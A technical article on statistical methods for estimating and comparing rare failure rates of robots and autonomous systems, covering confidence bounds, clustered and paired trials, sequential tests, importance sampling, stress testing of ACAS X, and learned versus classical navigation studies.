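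The usual "plus or minus" margin is unreliable with so few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for ten trials when the success rate is near 90%, which would put the upper limit at 109%. The exact interval for 9 successes in 10 trials is 55% to 99.7%.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, used a slightly tighter lower bound on the success rate. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which removes the excess caution that comes from counting in whole numbers. They tested a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% with 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50,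 and the bound was 3.5%.

These guarantees depend on how the tester collects the data. Vincent and colleagues recommend that testers write down, before the first run, how many runs they will do and what rule they will use to choose starting conditions. Continuing to test until the results look good violates the assumptions behind the guarantees, and so does testing through sunset, because the lighting changes.

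### Telling 1% from 2%

Comparing two systems takes more runs again, because both estimates are uncertain. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of runs per system is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

In the sample-size calculation, the value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. By the same calculation, distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,320 runs per system. At five minutes a run, testing both systems one after the other would take about 16 days of continuous running. Distinguishing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs per system.

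A typical laboratory test is much smaller. If each system gets 100 runs, the one that fails twice as often has about an 18% chance of recording fewer failures than the other and about a 21% chance of tying with it. Published comparisons of this size can therefore support claims about large differences but not about rare failures.

### Ten repeats in 50 places are not 500 tests

The BARN simulation qualifier runs each entry ten times in each of 50 hidden environments, for a total of 500 runs. But the ten runs in each environment share the same gaps and corners, so a robot that can't fit through the only gap will probably fail all ten.

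Suppose a robot runs ten times in each of 50 environments, always succeeding in 45 and always failing in the other five. Treating the runs as independent gives 50 failures in 500 and an interval of 7.5% to 13% for the failure rate. The repeats add no information in this extreme case, so the right count is 5 failures in 50, with an interval of 3% to 22%. If the robot never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% for 500 independent runs, but 5.8% if the test amounts to only 50.

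Most cases lie in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs in the same environment, $m$ repeats in each of $N$ environments are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 500 runs are worth about 91.

A tester can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole environments, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 50 environments at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten runs from each. It calculates the failure rate, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In the example above, this gives a range of roughly 2% to 18%.

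*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests models that predict a robot's motion, found that resampling pooled values rather than whole trajectories made intervals 1.42 times narrower on average and changed one verdict in 16. It also cautions against trusting the cluster bootstrap with very few clusters, since four trajectories allow only 256 distinct resamples. If the record contains no failures, every resample also contains none, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. A tester then has to use the rule of three instead, with the number of environments as $n$.

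The right statistical unit depends on the claim. Repeated trials in one warehouse help show how a robot performs there, but the number of buildings tested limits the evidence about how it will perform in new ones. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that for claims about how robot hands handle unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. Consecutive deliveries also form a cluster, because each begins where the last one left the robot and its surroundings. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated factory robots work without resets, therefore recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence within it.

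### Running both systems from the same start

Some starting points are harder than others, so a fair comparison tests both systems from the same ones. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five matched starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials overall, but both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the policies had started from different mixes of arrangements, either could have looked much better than the other.

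They also recommend alternating between the systems in one session, without telling the evaluator which is running. Conditions can change unnoticed between sessions. One of their policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a set of matched starts, but after the laboratory was rearranged, it failed all 8 runs from the same starts.

Pairing can also reduce the number of runs. Only pairs in which one system succeeds and the other fails help to tell the systems apart. If the failure rates are again 1% and 2%, and the better system fails only where the worse one also fails, about 1 pair in 100 differs, always in favor of the better system. Six such pairs are enough for significance at the 5% level. About 790 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six, compared with 2,320 runs per system without pairing. If the two systems fail independently, pairing does not reduce the number of runs.

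Paired results can be clustered too. An exact test can flip the sign of each cluster's difference in every possible combination and count how many combinations give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. With three courses as the clusters, there are eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, even if one robot does better on every course. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, instead uses a bootstrap that resamples both policies' results together, which keeps the pairs intact.

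### Stopping early

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the tester looks at the data only once. If the tester compares two equally good systems at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) proposed a test called STEP that lets the tester check the results after every pair of runs. The tester sets an error limit and a maximum number of runs in advance. The algorithm then calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping at each stage, and spreads the permitted error over all the stages. In one towel-folding experiment, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, and STEP needed 19 runs of each to distinguish them. But when a policy succeeded in 59% of runs in one set of conditions and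 68% in another, STEP reached no decision after 100 runs in each. If those were the true rates, the tester would have to allow about 500 runs to reach a confident decision.

The closest case to a rare failure was a simulated block-stacking task in which one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 runs of each policy to tell them apart. The statistics are the same if success and failure are swapped, so telling a 3% failure rate from one near zero would also take roughly 225 runs of each policy.

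Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit, with scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\right],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old systems, and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. If the new system is no better, $X$ has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester looks. With $\xi = 0.5$ and simple success or failure, $X$ rises by half when only the new system succeeds, falls by half when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss take it past 20. But with failure rates of 1% and 2%, about 97 pairs in 100 leave $X$ unchanged. Early stopping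 saves a lot when the difference is large, but it can't make rare failures turn up sooner.

Giving partial credit provides more information per run than recording only success or failure. On a set of real manipulation tasks, it cut the number of runs by about 45% compared with a fixed plan of 50 per policy and task. A navigation test could score the share of the route completed, but this too would give a safe stop and a crash at the same point the same score.

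Snyder and colleagues warn that shared starting points can make the two systems' results correlated and a test overconfident. To correct for this, they suggest keeping only one system's result from each start, chosen at random. A negative correlation is plausible in navigation, where a hand-built planner may fail at a narrow gap and a learned policy at an unfamiliar wall. The correction seems unnecessary for N-SCORE, because the expected change in $X$ depends only on the two average scores, whatever the correlation within a pair, as long as each new start is independent of the earlier ones. STEP's calculation, by contrast, treats the two results as independent.

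### What an average leaves out

Even a precise average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose two robots each make 100 trips. Robot A gets stuck on ten of them, and each rescue takes 5 minutes. Robot B never gets stuck but hits a glass door once, which causes a 50-minute delay. Both lose an average of half a minute per trip, and B has the higher success rate, 99% against 90%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them by averaging only the worst outcomes. For a loss $L$ and a chosen share $a$ of trips, it is the mean loss over the worst share $a$, or equivalently

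$$\text{CVaR}_a = \min_c\left\{c+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L-c,0)\right]\right\}.$$

For the worst 5% of trips, A's CVaR is 5 minutes and B's is 10, because B loses 50 minutes on one of its five worst trips and none on the other four. For the worst 1%, A's CVaR is still 5 minutes and B's is 50.

A CVaR estimate is only as reliable as its sample of bad trips. If B's true crash rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash, and its estimated CVaR would then be zero.

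Vincent and colleagues bounded the whole distribution of scores, since a policy with a good average may have an unacceptable tail. In a simple version, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, the true share of runs below any given score exceeds the observed share by at most $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$, with 95% confidence. With 50 runs that margin is 17 percentage points, far too wide to assess the worst 1%. Reducing it to one point takes about 15,000 runs. Their exact version is tighter, mainly in small samples, but the number of runs needed stays on the same scale. If only one threshold matters, such as passing within 2 cm of an obstacle, choosing it in advance and counting the runs that cross it requires fewer runs.

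### Extrapolating from near misses

Close passes are more common than collisions, and extreme value theory uses them to estimate how often contact will occur. The tester records the smallest clearance on each trip and picks a low threshold $u$. For trips that come closer than $u$, let $Y$ be the amount by which they fall short of it. A mathematical result from the 1970s says that, for many distributions and a sufficiently extreme threshold, $Y$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

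$$P(Y>y) = \left(1+\frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ the shape of the tail. When $\gamma = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Contact means that $Y$ reaches $u$, so the probability of contact per trip is the share of trips with a close pass times $P(Y>u)$.

In an invented record of 1,000 trips without contact, the robot came within 5 cm of an obstacle on 50 trips, and its closest distance on those trips averaged 4 cm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 contact in about 330 trips. Extreme value theory also uses the close passes, but its estimate depends heavily on $\gamma$. With the same 4 cm average, the estimate is 1 in 3,000 if $\gamma$ is 0, 1 in 1,150 if $\gamma$ is 0.2, and 1 in 155,000 if $\gamma$ is −0.2. Fifty close passes determine $\gamma$ only to within about 0.28 either way, so the record is compatible with all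 three estimates.

The method also assumes that collisions are a more extreme form of near misses. This is reasonable for a robot that wanders a few centimetres from its path, but a robot whose lidar misses a glass door may record ample clearance until it hits the door. An emergency stop that triggers at 2 cm changes the tail below 2 cm, where the tester may have no data. A deadlock involves no small clearance. Near misses can therefore help predict scrapes in narrow gaps, but not failures that don't show up in the clearance data.

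### The test-mileage argument

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the rule of three to estimate how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles are no worse takes 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went into use.

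The argument is much weaker for less severe events. At the cited figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the required failure-free distance falls to 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet would drive in about two months.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the arithmetic and looked for other evidence to add to the mileage. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) objected that the calculation ignores everything engineers know before testing begins. They proposed a cautious form of Bayesian inference that includes this knowledge, which can shorten the test if there are good grounds for the prior confidence. Those grounds may be easier to find for a hand-built system with a list of checked assumptions than for a learned policy. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*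 (2025) examines whether many simulated runs can narrow the confidence interval from a few real ones. The gain depends on how well simulated results match real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method of this kind that saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the two agree closely and none when they are unrelated. Liu and Feng address the curse of rarity by concentrating testing on the dangerous situations, for example through importance sampling.

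Ground robots face an easier version of the problem. To show fewer than one failure per 1,000 km, a robot has to drive about 3,000 km without a failure. At walking pace, 1 m/s, that takes 35 days of continuous driving, or three and a half days for a fleet of ten. But 3,000 km driven along the same corridor is evidence only about that corridor. Any software update that could affect navigation, whether a retrained network or a new padding value, also restarts the count unless the engineers can justify carrying over the old record.

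## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulation makes long tests faster because one computer can run many virtual robots at once, but testers still need just as many runs. He et al. tested a network that adjusts the leg movements of a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on bumpy ground. The robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs by falling, knocking its body or thighs, getting stuck or running out of time. At that rate, a tester who picks the bumps at random will need about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

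A hundred failures is a sensible target because the number of failures sets the precision. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. With failure probability $p$, one score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $N$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The relative error is the square root of that, divided by $p$:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

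In $N$ simulated runs with failure probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $Np$. A hundred failures give an estimate of $p$ with a relative error of about 10%. To get the same accuracy from fewer runs, the tester has to make failures more common in the simulation and still be able to calculate their original probability.

### Importance sampling

Let $p(s)$ be the probability that situation $s$ turns up in normal use, and $f(s)$ the probability that the robot fails in it. The tester chooses situations with different probabilities $q(s)$, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the overall failure rate $P$ unchanged:

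$$P = \sum_s p(s)f(s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,f(s).$$

The tester can therefore draw $N$ situations from $q$ and count each failure as $w = p/q$ instead of 1:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}].$$

Suppose a robot meets a tight gap on one trip in 1,000, fails there 40% of the time and never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.0004, and random testing needs about 250,000 trips to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%. Suppose the tester instead puts the tight gap on half of the simulated trips. To correct for this, each failure there is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 400 trips the robot meets the gap about 200 times and fails about 80 times, so the estimate is 80 × 0.002/400 = 0.0004, again with a relative error of 10%.

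Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, describe the ideal proposal, which draws only situations that lead to failure, in proportion to how often they occur. Every run then fails and has a weight of exactly $P$, so a single run is enough to calculate the failure probability. But a tester would already have to know $P$ and every way of failing to build this proposal, so practical methods try to approximate it.

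### How the estimate goes wrong

If the robot in this example also fails on one ordinary trip in 10,000, perhaps because of a sensor glitch, the true failure rate rises to 0.0005. The same test of 400 trips includes about 200 ordinary ones, and there is a 98% chance that none of them fails. The estimate is then near 0.0004, which is 20% too low. In the other 2% of tests, a failure on an ordinary trip, which has a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to 0.0054, about eleven times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, so the method is still statistically unbiased. But a tester who runs it once will probably get the low estimate, with 80 failures of equal weight and no sign that ordinary trips can also fail.

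A more aggressive proposal makes this worse. If 99% of the trips go to the tight gap, the variance is about 20 times that of plain random testing with the same number of trips. If all the trips go there, the ordinary failures never appear.

The usual protection is to keep drawing some situations at their normal frequency. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share $\alpha$ from a distribution $\mu_s$ concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the normal distribution $p$:

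$$q = \alpha\mu_s + (1-\alpha)p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{p}{q} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

Because no weight can exceed this limit, they could prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for a finite number of runs, even if some kinds of failure never turned up. When the test finds no failures, this bound is looser than the one from ordinary testing, at about $17/N$ against $3/N$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence. It does better when the test finds failures and the proposal covers them well. In a simulated braking task with two cars, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly as $1/N$, whereas the gap for the ordinary binomial bound shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. The task had few variables, which made the dangerous region easy to map.

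Long runs cause a different problem. If the tester changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a run is the product of its step weights, which soon becomes extreme even when each step weight is moderate. Suppose bumps normally appear at 10% of steps and the tester raises this to 20%. A step with a bump then has weight 0.5 and a step without one has weight 1.125. The effective sample size, $(\sum W)^2/\sum W^2$, where $W$ is the weight of a run, is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. In this example, 1,000 runs of 40 steps have an effective sample size of about 88. For a million runs of 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, it is about five.

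He and colleagues limited this by changing the probabilities only when it seemed worthwhile. They trained a small network to give each possible bump a risk score, and chose bumps uniformly at any step where no score was above 0.3. In simulated manipulation tests, they also returned to uniform choices once the product of the weights fell below 0.01. In matched runs of the original and improved Go2 systems, the improved system succeeded 681 times where the original failed, so the original failed at least 681 times in about 120,000 runs. Random testing would have produced about 43 failures. Physical tests benefited less. Fifty weighted trials with a real robot arm had an effective sample size of about 12.

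### The cross-entropy method

In both examples the tester knew roughly where the failures were. When the tester doesn't know, the cross-entropy method moves the proposal distribution towards them in stages. The tester needs a score that falls as failure gets closer. For a robot passing a pedestrian whose speed and sideways drift vary at random, this could be the smallest clearance between them on each run.

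1. Simulate a batch of encounters with normal pedestrian behaviour.
2. Keep the fifth of them with the smallest clearance, whether or not the robot touched anyone.
3. Fit a new distribution of speeds and drifts to these runs, weighting each by $p/q$.
4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution and repeat until at least a fifth of a batch ends in contact.
5. Draw a final batch from the last distribution and apply the importance-sampling formula.

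Step 3 can go wrong if the robot can fail in two ways. Suppose it hits pedestrians who drift far to the left or far to the right. A single bell curve fitted to both groups has its peak between them, where the robot hits no one. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly maps a complicated distribution onto a simple bell-shaped one. Searching in the simpler space covered separate failure regions better and used samples more efficiently. However, the flow for the paper's simplest test case, a wheeled robot, took 100,000 simulated runs to train. Training a flow probably makes sense only if testers will reuse it for several definitions of failure.

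The number of variables is another obstacle. A disturbance at every step can add hundreds of variables to a simulation, and describing the spread of a bell curve in 202 dimensions takes about 20,500 numbers. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) assumed that failures vary mainly along a few directions. With eight directions, describing the spread takes about 1,600 numbers. They tested this on four mathematical problems and on a 202-variable simulation of an F-16 whose automatic system had to pull it out of a dive while its angle sensors drifted. On all five, a proposal of this kind gave the most accurate estimate of the failure rate.

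Renganathan and Booth aim for hundreds of runs instead of thousands. They use the same runs to fit a lightweight statistical model of where the system fails and to estimate the failure rate, while earlier methods typically spent separate runs on each. Their sampling distribution always includes some normal situations, so it will cover every region with enough runs, but a few hundred may still miss a small region.

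### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F\mid F_{m-1}).$$

In the pedestrian example, the tester simulates 1,000 normal encounters and takes the 100 closest passes. If these were all within 20 cm, the probability of passing that close is about 0.1. The tester then makes small random changes to copies of the 100 runs, keeping a change only if the robot still passes within 20 cm and the change meets a further condition that preserves the original probabilities. The tester continues until there are 1,000 runs within 20 cm. The closest 100 of those define the next level, perhaps 9 cm, and the process repeats until the robot makes contact.

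If contact is the fourth level and each level has a probability of 0.1, splitting estimates a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from about 4,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 19%. Random testing would need about 280,000 runs to match that precision. The real error is larger because many runs descend from the same few ancestors. Kruse and colleagues point out that splitting can also take a long time to find every kind of failure for the same reason. Its advantage is that there are no weights to multiply.

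*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a related method, subset adaptive importance sampling, which updates a mixture of several proposal distributions. The paper reports accurate results on numerical test problems, not robots, for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The method's advantage over two existing methods grew as failures became rarer.

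Splitting and the cross-entropy method both depend on the score used to guide the search. Clearance works well for finding scrapes but can miss deadlocks, because a robot stuck two metres from an open gap has plenty of clearance. If, as theory suggests, hand-built planners tend to deadlock and learned policies tend to scrape, a search guided only by clearance would make the learned policies look worse by comparison.

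### Adaptive stress testing

Developers who want to fix a system may care less about its exact failure rate than about how it is most likely to fail. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, the aim is

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\ldots}\;\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure.}$$

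Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turned the search for failures into a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the environment rather than the vehicle. At each step the learner receives a reward of $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$, which is lower for less likely disturbances. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the distance from failure if the run ends safely. Suppose sideways lurches by a pedestrian follow a bell curve. One lurch of three standard deviations lowers the log-probability by 4.5, while three lurches of one standard deviation lower it by 1.5 in total. If both sequences cause a collision, the second is about 20 times as likely, and the search should settle on it.

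Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. At each step it either tries a new random disturbance or returns to one that has led to high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. It then completes the run with random disturbances and uses the final reward to update the whole branch. The software they tested did not expose its internal state, so the algorithm chose the seeds of the random-number generator and replayed them to get back to an earlier moment. The method can therefore test a neural network or a hand-built planner without access to the internal state of either.

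The search tested a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. It found near mid-air collisions, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react. In one, an aircraft was above the other when told to climb, but below it by the time the climb began. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some came from a real design flaw, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they never separated vertically. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

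### A list of failures is not a failure rate

The search had 2,000 attempts at each encounter and could choose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause trouble, so the 18 encounters in 100 are not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. Lee and colleagues also quote a conventional simulation of almost six million encounters, in which a later prototype had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000, about a thousand times lower.

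The most likely path can also draw attention away from a more common kind of failure. Suppose a robot has one way of hitting a door frame, with a probability of one in a million per trip, and a thousand ways of hitting a trolley, each with a probability of one in ten million per trip. The search should return the door frame collision, although the robot hits trolleys 100 times as often. A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, because the algorithm may have missed one.

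The two kinds of method work well together. Dietrich and colleagues first explored the simulator to map a region where failures seemed likely, then used that region to build the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

### Comparing two systems' failures directly

Lee and colleagues extended their method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, and a computer worked out the best advice for each situation. Because this is optimisation rather than training a neural network on examples, both systems are hand-built by the definitions used for ground robots, though people specified much less of ACAS X's behaviour directly.

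Differential stress testing runs two copies of the simulation with the same random seeds, one for each system. The reward goes up if the tested system fails and down if the other one does, so the search looks for situations in which only the tested system fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters with each system as the tested one and kept the ten best sequences from each search.

| | ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't |
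|---|---|---|
| Sequences found | 28 | 39 |
| Encounters they came from | 10 | 22 |

The number of encounters is more informative than the number of sequences, because sequences from the same encounter are often variations on one failure. Neither count is a rate, but both agree in direction with the conventional simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

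ACAS X, the safer system, avoided some of the older TCAS's failures but also had failures of its own. It gives its warnings later, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice, and combined with the pilots' delayed responses, this made the aircraft cross in altitude three times before they came too close.

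The same design would work for comparing a learned policy with a hand-built planner. Both would drive through copies of the same corridor, with the same wheel slip and pedestrians, while the search looked for cases where only the learned policy failed. A second search would need to look for cases where only the planner failed. Importance sampling could estimate how common each group of failures is.

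### Training on the failures

Once a search can produce failures, developers can also train on them. An early step came in 2023, when Feng and colleagues published *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. To test a road vehicle, they trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations for it, using only the safety-critical moments of each drive to overcome the curse of rarity. By 2026, Feng and colleagues had applied the idea to the vehicle itself, with a specialist driving policy that took over when the risk was high.

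He and colleagues applied this approach to robots. They trained a risk score on the outcomes of earlier runs and used it both to choose the specialist's training situations and to switch between the specialist and the original policy. The fairest comparison is with a policy that had extra training on randomly chosen situations and used the same kind of switch.

| Task | Original policy | Random extra training, with switch | Risk-guided extra training, with switch |
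|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on bumps (simulated Go2) | 0.036% | 0.034% | 0.015% |
| Arm tasks under random pushes (simulated) | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| Single-arm tasks from instructions (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| Two-arm tasks from instructions (simulated) | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
| Putting a banana on a plate (real arm) | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

In walking, six rounds of guided training reduced failures from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000 runs, with most of the reduction in the first three rounds. Letting the specialist take over at a lower risk score then reduced failures to 1.47 per 10,000, with no new training. The two training procedures used different settings and amounts of data.

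The experiment with an arm under random pushes provides cleaner evidence. After 12 rounds with the same training settings and the specialist always in control, the failure rate was 2.34% when training used guided situations and 3.36% when it used random ones. The result from the real arm is less certain than it looks, because it rests on 50 trials and the 95% interval for the difference between guided and random training is 0 to 9.9 percentage points.

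Training on failures also created new ones. In the matched Go2 runs, the final system turned 681 failures into successes but 335 successes into failures. These runs included deliberately risky bumps, so the counts don't directly predict failures in normal use. On the two-arm tasks, the specialist alone failed 16.3% of the time, more often than the original policy. The switch made the combined system slightly better than the original policy.

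The risk score determined which situations were used in training and in the walking and real-arm tests, and it also controlled the switch. If the score was low for some unusual kind of failure, the specialist would train on it very little, the switch might not react to it, and the test would rarely produce it. The weights keep the estimated rate correct on average, but a single test could easily miss such a failure, as in the two-scenario example.

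None of the five tasks required navigation. The Go2 had to cross a patch of uneven ground, but not find a route or choose between gaps. The results suggest that training on risky situations can reduce a learned policy's rare failures, but they don't show how large the reduction would be for a robot navigating a building.

### The simulator's failures and the robot's

All these methods measure how often the system fails in the simulator. Some errors in the simulator can be corrected without running it again. If a survey later shows that the tight gap in the earlier example turns up on one trip in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the tester can change the weights on the same 400 runs and recalculate the failure rate, which becomes 0.002.

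Reweighting can't add something that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated lidar always detects glass, no search will find a robot driving into a glass door because it failed to detect it. A simulator can also make a failure look more common than it is. Lee and colleagues found some near-collisions caused by a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. They expected such manoeuvres to be even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots get an earlier warning of nearby traffic that the simulator didn't include.

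A comparison between learned and hand-built navigation would be especially sensitive to simulator errors, because a camera-based policy needs realistic images while a lidar planner mainly needs accurate shapes. Unrealistic images would cause the policy to fail where it wouldn't in a real building, and simulated lidar with no measurement errors would hide failures that the planner would have there. Tests on real robots have measured some of these gaps between simulation and reality, but mostly for common failures.

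None of the studies above ran the same search on both a learned and a hand-built ground navigator, and it isn't clear that anyone has. The wheeled robot that Kruse and colleagues simulated with their normalizing flow only followed preset speed and turning commands, so it had no navigator to test.

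## Controlled comparisons in simulation and on real robots

Several groups have tested learned and hand-built navigators on the same task and counted how often each succeeded. The tests are far too small to measure how often rare failures occur, but some groups also recorded how the failed runs went wrong, and those records are often more informative than the success rates.

### Simulated buildings in 2019

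Mishkin and colleagues compared a classical pipeline with a learned agent in simulated houses and in 3D scans of real buildings. Both agents always received the distance and direction to the goal but had no map. The table gives their success weighted by path length, out of 100, averaged over three sets of buildings.

| Sensors | Classical | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 31.4 |
| Colour camera | 6.1 | 44.0 |
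| Colour camera and depth | 67.9 | 49.1 |

Without sensors, the classical agent drove straight toward the goal. It scored 45.9 because many goals had nothing in the way. Mishkin and colleagues recommended this "blind" agent as a baseline for this kind of task.

With a colour camera, the classical pipeline did much worse than driving blind. Its localisation software kept losing track of the robot's position, especially near plain walls and during turns on the spot, and each restart took about 4 of the 50 seconds allowed. Using a neural network to estimate depth from single images raised the score to about 43, still no better than driving blind. Even with a perfect depth sensor, localisation was the main weakness. When the simulator supplied the robot's true position, the average success rate rose from 73% to 90%, eliminating nearly two-thirds of the failures.

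The learned agent scored only 5 points lower without depth, but this is weak evidence of graceful degradation because the agent barely beat the blind classical agent even with every sensor available. The test also compared systems built for different sensors, so it did not measure how one system performs when its depth camera fails during a run.

The learned agent's results are now mostly of historical interest because it trained very briefly compared with later systems, some of which have driven for the equivalent of 80 years in simulation. The finding that a classical pipeline can collapse when its position estimate fails doesn't depend on how long the learned agent trained.

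### Three systems in six unfamiliar homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) report the fullest physical comparison in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. They took a small wheeled robot into six homes it had never seen and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. Three systems each attempted the same 60 searches, which took about 45 hours in total. A search succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of the right kind of object in at most 200 steps and with no more than 20 collisions.

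The classical and modular systems were almost the same. In both, a neural network trained on real photographs labelled the objects in each camera image, a depth camera located them on a floor map with 5 cm cells, and a hand-built planner worked out the route. They differed in how they chose where to look next. The classical system went to the nearest unexplored area, while the modular system used a learned policy to predict from the map where the target object, such as a toilet, was likely to be. The classical system therefore also relied on learning to recognise objects, and the comparison between the two systems tests only the module that chose where to look next.

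The end-to-end policy used images, the robot's position and the name of the object to choose one of four commands, without a map or planner. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left, turn 30 degrees right, or stop. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in a simulator.

According to the paper's headline figures, the classical system's success rate rose from 78% in simulation to 80% in the homes, and the modular system's rose from 81% to 90%, while the end-to-end system's fell from 77% to 23%. But the two end-to-end figures come from different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions, tried each on ten searches in one home, and tested the best one in all six homes.

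| System | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Modular | 81% | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| End-to-end, version taken to all six homes | 48% | 14 of 60 (23%) |

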